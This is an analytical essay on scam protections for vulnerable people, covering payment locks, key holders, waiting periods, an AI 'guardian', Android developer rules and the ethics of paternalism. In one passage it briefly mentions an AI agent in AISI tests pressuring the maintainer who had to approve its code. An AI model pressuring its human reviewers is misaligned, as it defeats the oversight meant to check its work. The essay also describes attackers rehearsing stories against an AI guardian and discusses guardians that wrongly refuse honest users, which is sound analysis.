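### Making her less worth persuading

A lock may also discourage attackers from trying. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to give way can be an advantage in bargaining. If Maureen can't open a lock, an attacker gains nothing by persuading her to open it.

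Suppose Maureen has £40,000, and a caller has a one-in-ten chance of talking her into sending everything she can. Without a lock, he would make £4,000 on average. If she has locked £38,000 and he can't get it unlocked, he would average only £200. A human scammer whose time costs more than that would do better to call someone else. An AI system that spends £10 on calls would still make a profit, so the lock is less of a deterrent to cheap attackers.

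For the lock to deter an attacker, he also has to know about it before he spends much effort. A pharmacy can put a sign on its door, but Maureen can't easily do the same. Her guardian could tell unknown callers that large payments need a second person's approval, but it shouldn't say whose, because that would tell the attacker whom to approach next. The announcement might also suggest that she has savings worth stealing.

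Attackers don't always believe what they hear about a lock. In September 1876 the James–Younger gang raided a bank in Northfield, Minnesota. The acting cashier, Joseph Heywood, told them that a time lock kept the safe shut. The safe was in fact unlocked, but Heywood kept refusing to open it and the robbers killed him. A greyed-out switch is more convincing than being told that a setting is locked, particularly if the caller can see Maureen's screen.

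Even a lock that attackers can't see may discourage them if enough people have one. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) studied LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, and overall car theft fell in cities where it became common. A visible lock might only have sent thieves to another car. Similarly, if most people in a city locked their savings, scammers would expect to make less money from every call there, including calls to people without a lock. About one in ten people in Singapore now uses Money Lock. That may be too few to change scammers' plans, though these customers hold a lot of money.

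### How attackers get past a lock

One way around the lock is to persuade the key holder. The Drift thieves got the two approvals they needed, and the AI agent in AISI's tests pressured the maintainer who had to approve its code. Both cases involved professionals whose job was to check such requests. An attacker could also imitate Maureen in a message to her daughter, so her daughter should ring her on a known number before approving anything.

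If the key holder asks questions, the attacker can coach Maureen on the answers, as happened with the Estonian customers who told stories about medical treatment. Money Safe's check has the same weakness, because staff look for answers that seem odd, and a well-prepared answer won't seem odd. An AI attacker could collect reports of what each bank asks and rehearse the answers with every victim.

Checks on facts are harder to rehearse for. A clerk could ask Maureen which account she plans to pay and compare it with accounts that other victims have reported, or ring the company she says she is investing with, using a number from an official register. The clerk could also ask her to put away her phone so that nobody could prompt her.

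The recovery route can be easier than the normal one. According to Seedly's comparison, OCBC customers who were overseas in 2024 could ask the bank to unlock their money by sending a message through its app or website. Hong Kong banks may arrange a different check in exceptional circumstances if a customer can't visit. Some people need these alternatives because they are ill, disabled or abroad, but if the bank doesn't verify the reason, an attacker can give a false one.

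Singapore's retirement fund has a "Safety Switch" with a similar weakness. Members aged 55 and over can use it to shut off online access and stop withdrawals immediately, but they can reverse it in person or with help from a hotline. Maureen can ring the hotline while a scammer listens, so her protection depends on the hotline's checks. Remote reversal could require a longer wait and a call back to a known number to make up for the lack of a meeting.

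Finally, the attacker can take money that isn't locked. Banks advise customers to keep enough unlocked for everyday expenses, and the median loss in Singapore in the first half of 2026 was only S$1,350. In most cases a lock would therefore make little difference to the loss.

But it could prevent some of the largest losses. The 4.7% of cases with losses of at least S$100,000 accounted for at least 47% of all the money lost, even if every other victim lost the maximum for the size range the police put them in. Some of the victims of these large losses were companies, but many individuals also lost far more than a month's expenses.

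A lock on savings also doesn't stop a victim from borrowing. If a scammer finds that Maureen has locked £38,000, he might tell her to take out a loan and repay it when she can unlock the money. Other scammers may falsely claim that the lock requires a payment, as in the fake Money Safe messages that 陳 reported.

### Who should hold the key to Maureen's guardian?

An AI guardian could itself decide whether to loosen a setting, and refuse whenever it concluded that someone was manipulating Maureen. It is always available, may know that she met this man only four months ago, and can ask about him without telling anyone else.

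The main problem is that an attacker could practise on the guardian. He could buy the same one, try thousands of stories on his own copy, and then use the successful ones on every customer. This is the shared flaw that Littlewood and Strigini describe. He couldn't practise this way on Maureen's daughter. If Maureen passed his story on to the guardian, it would also find no sign that she was lying, because she would believe the story.

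A sensible compromise lets the guardian make a check stricter but never waive it. If it detects that Maureen's request follows a long call from a stranger, it could add a day's wait or ask her daughter to ring first. An attacker who completely fools the guardian avoids these extra steps but still faces the ordinary lock.

The guardian's provider may also become a key holder by accident. If its support staff can override a lock, attackers will ring them or tell Maureen to. The provider could prevent this by building the guardian so that support staff can explain the unlocking process but can't shorten it. This would also protect Maureen from a dishonest employee. The restriction would be inconvenient if her daughter lost her phone, so the design needs a backup that doesn't depend on either of them persuading the provider.

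A waiting period would work as the backup. Suppose Maureen's daughter normally has to approve any request to remove the payment hold, but the hold also comes off after 30 days if Maureen asks again at the end. The guardian notifies her daughter when the wait starts. If her daughter has died or ignores the messages, Maureen can still get the hold removed. A false friend could wait out the 30 days, but at the earlier doubt rate of 0.02 a day, about 45% of victims would come to doubt him by then even if nobody else intervened. The guardian should apply the same rule to a change of key holder, or the false friend could get Maureen to replace her daughter with someone he controls.

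Maureen's three protections don't all need the same lock. Blocking changes during calls with strangers would suit her approved list, because she will often have good reasons to add a contact and can easily do it later. Her payment hold needs the stronger lock, with her daughter as key holder and the 30-day backup, because removing it exposes everything in her current account. Her bank is the best place to lock her long-term savings, since a hold on her phone doesn't stop her from withdrawing them at a branch. Locking the monitoring of her messaging app would help least, because the attacker can ask her to switch apps.

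## What do hard-to-remove protections cost the people they protect?

Maureen may go years without meeting a competent scammer, but her locks will obstruct her whenever she wants to do something unusual with her own money or phone. Most of the burden of a strict guardian therefore falls on honest users, including many whom nobody would ever have deceived.

### Four days' wait to buy gold

On a Friday afternoon in January 2025, a New Zealander told his bank to pay NZ$500,000 from his savings for gold. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme, which handles complaints about the country's banks, calls him "Antonio" in its case note *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer’s instructions over fraud concerns* (2026). The bank asked for signed instructions, which he sent immediately, but it then refused to act on them because the sum was large, it considered gold a high-risk investment, and Antonio had fallen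 for a scam a week earlier.

Nobody at the bank explained this at the time. Antonio rang several times over the weekend, and on Monday the bank told him its concerns and what evidence would help. He supplied the evidence promptly. By the next day he had heard nothing, so he arranged the payment another way. The exchange rate had moved by then, and the gold cost him an extra NZ$5,000.

The Banking Ombudsman Scheme found that the bank was entitled to refuse and didn't owe Antonio the NZ$5,000, but that its service was neither prompt nor efficient. Antonio accepted the bank's offer of NZ$1,000 for the poor service and NZ$500 for lost interest. In the scheme's statement on the case, Banking Ombudsman Nicola Sladden said that such checks can be seen as "a small price to pay" to avoid losing thousands of dollars to a scam.

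On these figures, she is probably right about the check itself. The delay cost Antonio 1% of the payment, so it was worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of saving the whole sum. A chance that high seems a reasonable guess for a recent scam victim buying half a million dollars' worth of gold. But the hold could save the money only by stopping him from paying, and he found another way to pay within four days, as a deceived customer might also have done.

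Much of the delay also had little to do with checking. If the bank had told Antonio on Friday what evidence it wanted, he could have sent it that day. Explaining the requirements helps an attacker prepare false documents, but the bank explained them three days later anyway.

Telling the bank about a payment beforehand doesn't always prevent a hold. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Customer's instruction did not release bank from obligation to check crypto-currency payment* (2025) describes a man, "Steven", who told his bank on the day he wanted to buy NZ$20,000 of cryptocurrency. The bank's fraud system still stopped the payment and blocked his access to internet banking. The fraud team left him a message and he rang back about ten minutes later, but he hung up twice on hearing that the wait was 40 minutes. He claimed that missing the best time to buy had cost him NZ$9,000. The Scheme didn't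 uphold this complaint either.

It was reasonable to give Steven's call little weight, because deceived customers make such calls too. In another case from the Banking Ombudsman Scheme, a customer following a scammer's instructions rang his bank to raise his limit for a transfer equivalent to A$300,000. The bank raised it, and later called him to confirm the details before releasing the money. Banks can answer the phone faster, but they can't use a customer's openness about his plans to tell whether he is being deceived.

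These complaints show how holds cause losses, but not how often they do so. Sandra Horma of the Estonian Banking Association told a seminar that banks already stop more than half of fraudulent payments, according to a summary by Estonia's central bank (Eesti Pank, 2026). To judge whether that is a good result, customers would also need to know how many legitimate payments the banks stop.

### Ordinary calls, and people who need help

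A block that depends on a simple fact, such as whether a call is in progress, also stops everyone who meets that condition for an innocent reason. Estonia's abandoned block on entering Smart-ID codes during calls would have stopped friends from buying tickets together while on a call. Smart-ID's creator, Kalev Pihl, told ERR News that he had found more such uses than he first expected.

In *Banks fail to implement measures against Smart-ID phishing*, Paršovs, a security researcher at the University of Tartu, notes that bank helplines use Smart-ID to identify customers who call. A general block on entering codes during calls would presumably have stopped this use too. Paršovs's own point is that banks warn customers not to approve Smart-ID requests during suspicious calls, but then train them to approve such requests by phone.

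Estonian banks have since begun to adopt a less disruptive measure, which still lets friends on a group call buy their tickets. A scammer could previously start a login in the victim's name and get her to approve it while they talked. According to ERR News' *Banks taking on scammers with new Smart-ID+ upgrade*, the new version shows a QR code that the customer has to scan with her app, so she must start the login herself. A board member of the company behind Smart-ID says the old attacks "are now over". But this measure mainly stops a caller from using the victim's identity. A customer who believes his story can still log in and send the money herself. The block on codes during calls would have interrupted that customer too.

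In-call blocks may be hardest on people who need someone to talk them through using their phone. Android stops users from granting the accessibility permission, which exists to help disabled people, during calls with strangers. Suppose a man who is losing his sight rings a charity's helpline to set up an app that reads the screen aloud. He would have to hang up before granting the permission, unless he had saved the charity's number as a contact. If a guardian treated new contacts as strangers for a few weeks, saving the number shortly before the call wouldn't help.

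Android's procedure for unverified apps raises a similar problem, because the restart that Forsythe describes cuts off an honest helper's remote access as well as a scammer's. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many disabled people these measures affect. Google could find out fairly cheaply by watching some of them set up a phone with remote help, and could then exempt helplines whose numbers it had verified.

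### The dispute over Android

Critics of Google's rules for Android developers worry less about lost time and money than about who ends up in control. Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), an open letter with 54 signatories, asks Google to stop requiring developers to register with it even if they distribute apps outside its store. The signatories include EFF, the Free Software Foundation and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers. Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* reports that a petition against the rules had more than 318,500 signatures.

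One objection to developer verification is that useful apps will disappear. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, says it can't continue in its present form. *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*, from It's FOSS, explains that making volunteers register their identities would go against what F-Droid stands for. F-Droid also can't register the apps in its own name, because that would give it a kind of exclusive ownership of other people's work. EFF expects some developers to stop making Android apps. The open letter also raises concerns about developers in countries under sanctions and activists whose governments treat their work as a crime.

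Google has replied with concessions. Pogorelec reports that, besides the advanced flow and the free accounts for students and hobbyists, Google has published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores and says that registering an app takes less than ten minutes. These concessions help developers who are short of time or money, but not those who can't safely give their names. Registered apps make up over 99% of installs, according to Google, but an unregistered app with a few thousand users may be very important to them.

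Another objection, raised in the letter, is that central registration would give Google the power to disable any app on the whole Android system. Keep Android Open calls the advanced flow "not a solution" because Google delivers it through Google Play Services, which it can update without changing the operating system, so Google could restrict or remove the flow at any time without asking users. This is a fair criticism of any lock whose maker also controls the way to unlock it. But the campaign goes too far when it says that all apps from unregistered developers "will be blocked", since the same page lists the steps for installing them.

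The letter says nobody has shown that Android's existing safeguards are insufficient, while Google points to its malware figures. Techzine's *Google to require registration for Android developers, starting in September* quotes Google as finding malware 50 times more common in apps from outside sources, while Forsythe's figure is over 90 times. Neither figure shows that checking developers' identities would make those sources safer. The letter also lists Play Protect, "which users can choose to enable or disable", among the sufficient safeguards, but this is a weak example because phone scammers ask their victims to disable it.

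EFF asks why Google needs to see a developer's driving licence to judge whether an app is safe. In Android Authority's *Android's new sideloading rules are here* (2026), Sameer Samat, who runs Google's Android business, says verification tells users who an app comes from so that they can decide whether to trust that person. He says it isn't meant to show whether the app is safe. Knowing the source would help a careful user more than someone who already trusts the caller recommending the app.

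Maureen probably installs everything from Google Play, so the rules hardly inconvenience her. They mostly burden developers and enthusiasts, which may explain why 82% of respondents in a poll reported by Keverenge called the new procedure overkill or said it made Android less open. The respondents were self-selected readers of a website for Android enthusiasts, and few of them were likely to be the scam victims Google had in mind.

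### When the trusted contact is the abuser

A company that holds the key is at least distant, but a relative who holds the key to Maureen's payment hold may live with her and may not act in her interests.

In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues studied how abusive partners use technology, with 39 survivors and 50 professionals as participants. Many of the abusers needed no technical skill because they used the ordinary menus of phones and accounts that they owned, had set up, or could open with a password they knew or had forced out of the victim. Freed and colleagues call such an abuser a "UI-bound adversary", an authorised but hostile user who works through the normal interface.

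A guardian with a key holder would give an abusive key holder more settings to use against the person it protects. Suppose Maureen's husband controls her list of approved contacts. He could remove her friends and refuse to put them back. If the guardian notified him of large payments, he would learn that she had put down a deposit on a flat. Caregivers already have much of this power over people with a RAZ phone.

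The asymmetric rule makes this worse. People can safely tighten their own settings immediately, but here the husband could cut Maureen off in seconds, and she would need his consent to undo it. A key holder should therefore be able to refuse a request to loosen a setting, but should need the protected person's agreement to tighten one. A caregiver for someone who can no longer make such decisions may need wider powers, preferably with another person checking their use.

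Changing the key holder is harder to get right. Telling the old key holder about the change protects Maureen from a false friend who wants her daughter removed from that role. But if the old key holder is an abusive husband, the same notice warns him that his wife may be about to leave, when she may be in the most danger.

One solution is to separate what a key holder can see from what has to happen before the lock opens. Maureen could end her husband's access immediately, without notifying him, while the payment hold stayed on and the key passed to a bank branch. A false friend who persuaded her to remove her daughter as key holder would still need a bank clerk to believe his story. There is a precedent for ending access immediately in Apple's Safety Check, introduced in 2022 for people in abusive relationships, which lets iPhone users quickly stop sharing information with others.

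A drawback of this design is that a daughter who doesn't know Maureen has removed her can't raise the alarm. The branch could partly make up for this by asking Maureen in private why she made the change.

### How many honest requests does a delay hold up?

In the earlier example, a guardian received 5,000 honest requests a year to loosen a setting and 1,000 that attackers had prompted. Suppose that making every request wait a day stops half of the attacks. The guardian then delays 5,000 honest requests to stop 500 attacks, or ten for each attack stopped.

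In general, the number of honest requests delayed for each attack stopped is

*H* / (*A* × *s*),

where *H* is the number of honest requests covered by the delay, *A* is the number of attack requests it covers, and *s* is the share of those attacks it stops.

Now suppose that only high-stakes settings, such as the payment hold, the transfer limit and the choice of key holder, have a delay. Attackers want to change these settings more than most people do, so say that 800 of the 1,000 attack requests involve them, compared with only 1,000 of the 5,000 honest requests. All of these numbers are invented.

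| Requests that wait a day | Honest requests delayed | Attacks stopped | Honest delays per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 500 | 10 |
| High-stakes only | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 |
| Low-stakes only | 4,000 | 100 | 40 |

A delay limited to high-stakes settings stops four-fifths of the attacks that a delay on all settings would stop, and it holds up a fifth as many honest people. The last row is the most useful for a designer because it shows the effect of extending the delay to the remaining settings. Those extra delays hold up 40 honest people for each attack they stop, compared with an average of ten across all settings.

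If a day's delay costs an honest user £10 on average and a high-stakes attack costs its victim £5,000, delaying high-stakes requests costs honest users £10,000 and saves victims £2 million. If low-stakes attacks cost £200 each, delaying low-stakes requests costs £40,000 and saves £20,000. However, a setting that looks harmless can belong in the high-stakes group if loosening it gives an attacker control of the phone.

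The number of honest users delayed per attack stopped depends heavily on the attackers. If victims come to doubt a false friend at a rate of 2% a day, a one-day wait would stop about 16 of the 800 high-stakes attacks. Honest users would wait as long as before, but the guardian would delay about 63 of them for each attack it stopped. If AI makes patient attackers like these more common, the same delay will become harder to justify, and lengthening it would make honest users wait longer too.

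Averages can also hide very unequal losses. Most people lose almost nothing when a payment goes out a day late, but a few lose a house or, like Antonio, thousands of dollars. A provider could reduce the total losses considerably by letting people start the waiting period for a named payment early, and by staffing a phone line for other cases.

### What people do when protection annoys them

The calculation assumes that everyone keeps the guardian, but some people will turn it down or give it up. Few people have adopted account protection when it was optional. In 2018 Grzegorz Milka, a Google engineer, said that fewer than one in ten active Google accounts used two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Google didn't make it compulsory at the time because it feared driving users away. Twitter reported that only 2.3% of its active accounts used any form of two-step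 verification in the second half of 2020.

Both figures are old, and two-step verification is much less demanding than a strict mode. Neither Google nor Apple seems to have published how many people use Android's Advanced Protection or Lockdown Mode, Apple's equivalent for people at risk of sophisticated hacking. Figures on how many people turn these modes off again would be even more useful. A provider could publish the share of users who still had a mode on after a month, and ask the others why they turned it off.

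Money Lock has done much better, with about one in ten people in Singapore using it. One likely reason is that customers can choose to lock only savings they don't expect to need soon. The rest of their money stays unprotected. A hold on every payment would cover more of it but get in the way far more often.

A milder protection can prevent more harm than a strict one if more people keep it. Suppose a strict hold stops 60% of attacks on the people who keep it and a mild hold stops 30%. If one user in ten keeps the strict hold and four in ten keep the mild one, the strict hold prevents 6% of all attacks and the mild hold 12%. This assumes that both groups are equally at risk. The people who choose the strictest settings are probably more careful than average, so the strict hold would prevent less than 6%.

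Estonian banks have discussed letting customers choose to have their payments go through after two days instead of within ten seconds, according to ERR News' *Banks*. The law allows banks to offer this only as an option. Customers who signed up would already have thought about fraud, and those who most need the delay might never look for the setting.

Some people will leave for a product with fewer restrictions. Techzine notes that Google's rules don't apply to uncertified devices, such as Amazon's Fire tablets and some Huawei devices. An enthusiast who switches to one of these to avoid a day's wait may lose other protections too. Companies compete for such customers, and convenience was one reason the South Korean cryptocurrency exchanges suspended their withdrawal delays.

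Google took this reaction into account when it chose the length of Android's wait. Android Authority reports that the company worked with power users to find a delay that was annoying but not a deal-breaker. That was a sensible way to keep them on Android, but it meant the people with the least to gain from the wait helped set its length. Google could let users who want more protection, such as Maureen, choose three days instead of one without making enthusiasts wait longer.

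Very short waits have the opposite problem, because people get used to them. Pihl told ERR News that if Smart-ID made users pause briefly before entering a PIN, within a week they would learn to wait before picking up their phones. The pause would delay every payment by a few seconds, and users would soon stop using those seconds to think.

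## Is it paternalism to make protection hard to remove, and when is that justified?

The bank that delayed Antonio's gold purchase may have judged the risk correctly, but the money was his. He could object that the bank had no right to protect him from his own decision, even if the delay had cost him nothing.

Making protection hard to remove can be criticized as paternalism. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent and for her own good. Maureen may have consented to a lock she set up herself, in which case it isn't paternalism by this definition. A bank that holds a payment because it would have to refund the loss is partly protecting itself, so it is acting only partly for the customer's good.

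### Stopping a man on a bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man didn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge might hold, Mill thought others should warn the man and let him decide, unless he was a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

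Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism stops someone from harming herself only if her choice is substantially non-voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides voluntary choices. Feinberg defended only the soft kind. He also argued that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more voluntary it has to be before others should leave it alone. This supports stricter checks on Maureen's life savings than on a photo app.

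Stopping Maureen from sending her savings to a thief is soft paternalism if she thinks she is moving them to a safe account, while stopping her from making an investment she wants and knows is risky is hard paternalism. Her 24-hour payment hold delays her in both cases. Feinberg's view can justify a short hold as time to find out which case she is in, but the justification is weaker if nobody, including Maureen, uses the time to check.

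### Tying oneself to the mast

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster treats such self-binding as a rational way to deal with a foreseeable weakness. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) had used the same story to argue that the crew could ignore Ulysses' change of mind because it was exactly the change he had wanted to guard against.

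On this view, Maureen's daughter respects her mother's autonomy when she refuses to remove the payment hold during a frightening call. Maureen has expressed two conflicting wishes, and her daughter follows the one Maureen formed calmly, for situations like this.

Schelling was less sure that a person's earlier wish should always override the later one. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, he discusses a woman who asks her doctor before labour to withhold anaesthetic even if she demands it during the birth. Once she is in pain, she knows something about it that she didn't know when she made the plan.

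Psychiatrists and patients face this problem with Ulysses contracts. A person with bipolar disorder, for example, can sign instructions while she is well, asking doctors to treat her in a future episode even if she refuses at the time. Critics worry that doctors could use such documents to coerce patients who are still able to decide for themselves. But when Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 565 people in Britain who reported having bipolar disorder, they found that 82% endorsed the idea. Most of these supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

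Only some of this support extends to Maureen's lock. A Ulysses contract takes effect when doctors find that the patient has become ill in the way she described, but the lock applies whenever Maureen asks to loosen a setting, and she will usually be thinking clearly then.

The argument also requires that she chose the lock herself. If the guardian came with the lock already on, or a nephew set it up for her, nobody can claim to be only carrying out her wishes. Even if she did choose it, there are limits to what she can consent to. Mill thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up entirely. She would give up much less freedom by accepting a lock that never opened, but it raises a similar objection.

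### When the later self has learned something

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise never to consent. In middle age he asks her to consent to revoking it.

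The wife is a key holder, and it isn't obvious what she should do. The older man may have become selfish, as he feared, or he may have learned something about farming or his family's needs that the younger man didn't know. Maureen might set up a lock at 70 and at 72 want to lend money to a friend she has made since. At 70 she hadn't met this friend, so it isn't clear why her earlier judgement should count for more.

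Self-binding is easiest to justify when it guards against changes of mind that Maureen predicted, such as giving in to panic. She wasn't trying to protect herself from new knowledge. A wait can help to separate panic from knowledge, because panic is likely to fade sooner than anything she has learned about her friend. But it can't separate true beliefs from false ones that last.

A better answer to the objection is to let the later Maureen decide, but only after a delay. Under the earlier proposal, her payment hold comes off after 30 days if she asks again, even if her daughter never agrees. Her earlier choice then slows a change of mind but doesn't prevent it. When she chooses the lock, she should know that she may still lose something by waiting, such as the chance to help a friend who needs the money that week.

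### Who decides that someone has been manipulated?

Defenders of strict locks often reply that manipulated consent isn't voluntary, so refusing to act on it is only soft paternalism. This argument works well for clear cases of deception, since nobody wants to pay a thief who is posing as their bank. But somebody still has to decide whether the person asking to remove the protection is being deceived.

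Successful persuasion doesn't prove manipulation. Many people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments came to support a policy they had opposed. Some may have been swayed by false claims and others by a good argument. A guardian that treated every such change as involuntary could overrule Maureen whenever she had taken advice from a capable AI, even good advice. A safer test is whether someone lied to her about a fact that matters to the decision, such as who he is or where the money will go.

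Maureen's disagreement with the guardian isn't proof that she is being deceived either, because she would insist that her friend is genuine whether or not she was. The evidence should come from elsewhere, such as from other victims who have reported the same account.

Even an accurate guardian would sometimes be wrong. In the earlier example, attackers prompted 1,000 requests to loosen a setting, and another 5,000 requests were honest. If the guardian recognises 90% of the first group and wrongly suspects 5% of the second, it will refuse 900 deceived people and 250 others. More than a fifth of its refusals would then override a free choice. That error rate would be tolerable for a short delay while someone checks, but much less so for a final refusal.

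The guardian's maker also has its own interests. A company that earns money while the guardian stays on could describe a user's wish to leave as a sign of manipulation, and its guardian might classify a competitor's advertisement as manipulation too. A bank has a reason to hold too many payments if it must refund losses, and less reason to hold enough if it doesn't. A guardian can reasonably impose a short delay on its own judgement, but a person who gains nothing from the decision should decide whether it can keep refusing after that.

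### Holds that the customer didn't choose

Existing measures range from locks that customers choose to restrictions that the police impose against their wishes.

| Measure | Who starts it | Did the customer choose it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money Lock and Money Safe | Customer | Yes | Until she unlocks the money |
| Vietnam's transfer rule | Bank, by a set threshold | By default, but she can decline | At least 24 hours |
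| Singapore banks' lock on large transfers | Bank, by a set threshold | No | Up to 24 hours |
| UK payment delays | Bank, if it suspects fraud | No | Up to 4 business days |
| Estonia's payment suspensions | Bank, if a payment is suspicious | No | Temporary |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Broker, if it suspects exploitation | No | Up to 55 business days |
| Singapore's restriction orders | Police | No | Up to 180 days |

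British banks normally have until the end of the next business day to process or refuse a payment. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take up to 72 hours more, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. Under guidance from the FCA, the financial regulator, the total can be up to four business days. To delay a payment this way, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that the bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and must need the extra time to question the customer or a relevant third party.

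The Independent's *Bank payments could be delayed by three days under new anti-fraud rules* reports that the bank must tell the customer about the delay and what she must do to end it. Which? wanted the draft rules to make the bank's reasons more useful to her. Under the regulations from HM Treasury (2024), the bank is also liable for any charges and interest she owes because of the delay, whether or not the payment goes through. This is a good rule for any imposed hold, because having to pay for its mistakes gives the bank a reason to make fewer of them.

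The British rules treat customers differently according to how well they can look after themselves. Freshfields notes that larger businesses can agree with their bank to give up this protection, but consumers, very small businesses and charities can't. The rules are only partly paternalistic, because they also support a requirement, in force since 7 October 2024, for payment firms to reimburse many fraud victims. A British bank that stops a payment may therefore be saving its own money.

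Estonian banks usually have less of their own money at stake. A lawyer quoted by ERR News says that if a customer gives their security credentials to a scammer on the phone, the bank doesn't treat the payment as unauthorised. The new law allows banks to suspend suspicious payments, talk to the police and share information with other financial institutions. Horma expects some customers to object, because people are generally convinced they want their payments to go through. She says banks want to act when it is clear to them that a customer is dealing with a scammer. This is a demanding standard if banks keep to it, but they decide what counts as clear.

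Rule 2165 of FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults who the broker reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of an impairment. The broker can hold a payment or transaction for up to 15 business days if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer financially. It can extend the hold to 25 days if its own review supports the suspicion, and to 55 if it has also reported the case to a state authority or a court. A capable 66-year-old therefore has less control over her account than an equally capable 64-year-old. Older customers may be at greater risk on average, but that is weak evidence of whether a particular customer's choice is voluntary.

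### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, is the strongest of these measures. In the speech introducing the bill for the government, *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025) said victims had made the transfers themselves in 86% of scam reports from January to September 2024, and that these cases accounted for 94% of losses. Some victims kept paying after their family, their bank and the police had all told them they were being scammed, and nobody had the legal power to stop them. One 64-year-old woman lost about S$400,000 over roughly two years to a man who said he worked on an oil rig.

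The *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (LawPlayer's copy, 2025) lets a police officer order banks to block a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. The officer must have reason to believe that the person will send or hand money to a scammer, or borrow money to benefit one. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, considering how long the police, relatives or others need to reduce the risk. The government has promised to use orders only as a last resort.

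An order lasts up to 30 days. Police can cancel it early or extend it up to five times, by up to 30 days each time, for a maximum of 180 days. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), the order goes to the seven major retail banks by default, and the person can apply to the police for access to money for daily expenses and bills.

She can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, who can decide the case from documents without a hearing. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the Commissioner's decision is final.

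The police have used this power less than the government expected. Sun predicted five to ten orders a month, which would have meant about 38 to 75 by mid-February 2026. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports 12 orders by 15 February. Of these, nine were still in force, two had reached the legal maximum, and the police had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk. Ten of the 12 people had asked for living expenses, and the police had approved their requests.

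The low number suggests restraint, though it could also mean that police don't hear about many cases in time. Two of the three orders that had ended had expired. We can't learn much from so few cases about how often people change their minds, but they do show that six months is sometimes too short.

### The woman who still believed

The first order concerned a 75-year-old woman who had sent about S$600,000 over three years to scammers who used AI to impersonate Elon Musk on video calls. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a S$67,000 transfer made her bank suspicious in April 2025, and that police issued the order on 10 July. They extended it five times, and it ended on 5 January 2026.

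She never accepted that anyone had deceived her. AsiaOne's *Elon Musk 'needed' her to save his business* reports that, after the order, she contacted an estate agent to sell her home and, when her husband refused, told him she wanted a divorce. She was diagnosed with psychosis in late 2025. In March 2026, her daughters said that she still talked to "Musk". One of them called the order the best thing that had ever happened to their family.

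Mill's bridge example doesn't quite cover this case. The man on the bridge hasn't heard the warning, but she had heard it many times and thought the people warning her were wrong. Feinberg could still call her choice involuntary, because she wanted to help Elon Musk and the money was going to someone else. A critic could reply that weighing evidence is part of running one's own life, even when done badly. The diagnosis makes the case easier to judge in hindsight, but the police issued the order months earlier.

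Her choice also affected her husband, because the money was his life savings too and the family needed it for his heart surgery in January. Stopping her was partly a way to protect him, and preventing harm to others isn't paternalism. Sun made a similar argument about victims' families and the public money spent on supporting victims. Eugene Tan, a law professor quoted in TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts*, said the law might be another example of Singapore's "nanny state", but that the government saw scams as a burden on families and society. This argument needs limits, because gambling and unwise business ventures also hurt families. The Act sets a limit by applying only to specified offences, not to foolish spending in general.

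A man in his seventies, whom AsiaOne calls Charlie, put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a fake trading app. Police spent more than two weeks trying to convince him that it was a scam, then in November 2025 issued an order restricting his account. He realised the truth in January, when he tried to withdraw his money and couldn't. His "trading mentor" had also sent him money from other victims, so the restriction may have protected other people too.

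The police order in the woman's case mainly gave her family time. Her daughters now manage her finances under a lasting power of attorney, which a person has to sign while she can still make such decisions. She had therefore agreed to the protection that outlasted the order.

### Critics who voted for the law

Several opposition members of Parliament supported the bill but wanted it to leave people more choice. In *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, Jamus Lim (2025) called the bill "a significant intrusion into private transactions". He doubted that police could reliably recognise a scam in advance, especially if scammers used AI to tailor their approach, and asked whether a freeze might only postpone the loss. He suggested letting people opt out in advance, or choose a trusted friend or relative, rather than the police, to freeze their transactions.

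In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, Poa (2025) argued that account holders have the right to decide how to use their own money. Her version of the opt-out would require a request in person, a counselling session and a 30-day wait, which applies the asymmetric rule to a law instead of a phone. She also wanted police to consider a social worker's views before issuing an order, because a victim who is in love with the scammer may become desperate when she can't send him money.

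Giam (2025), in *Protection from Scams Bill*, pointed out that banks have traditionally had a duty to follow their customers' instructions. He thought changing this duty was justified, but noted that many scams take only minutes, which is too fast for the police to intervene.

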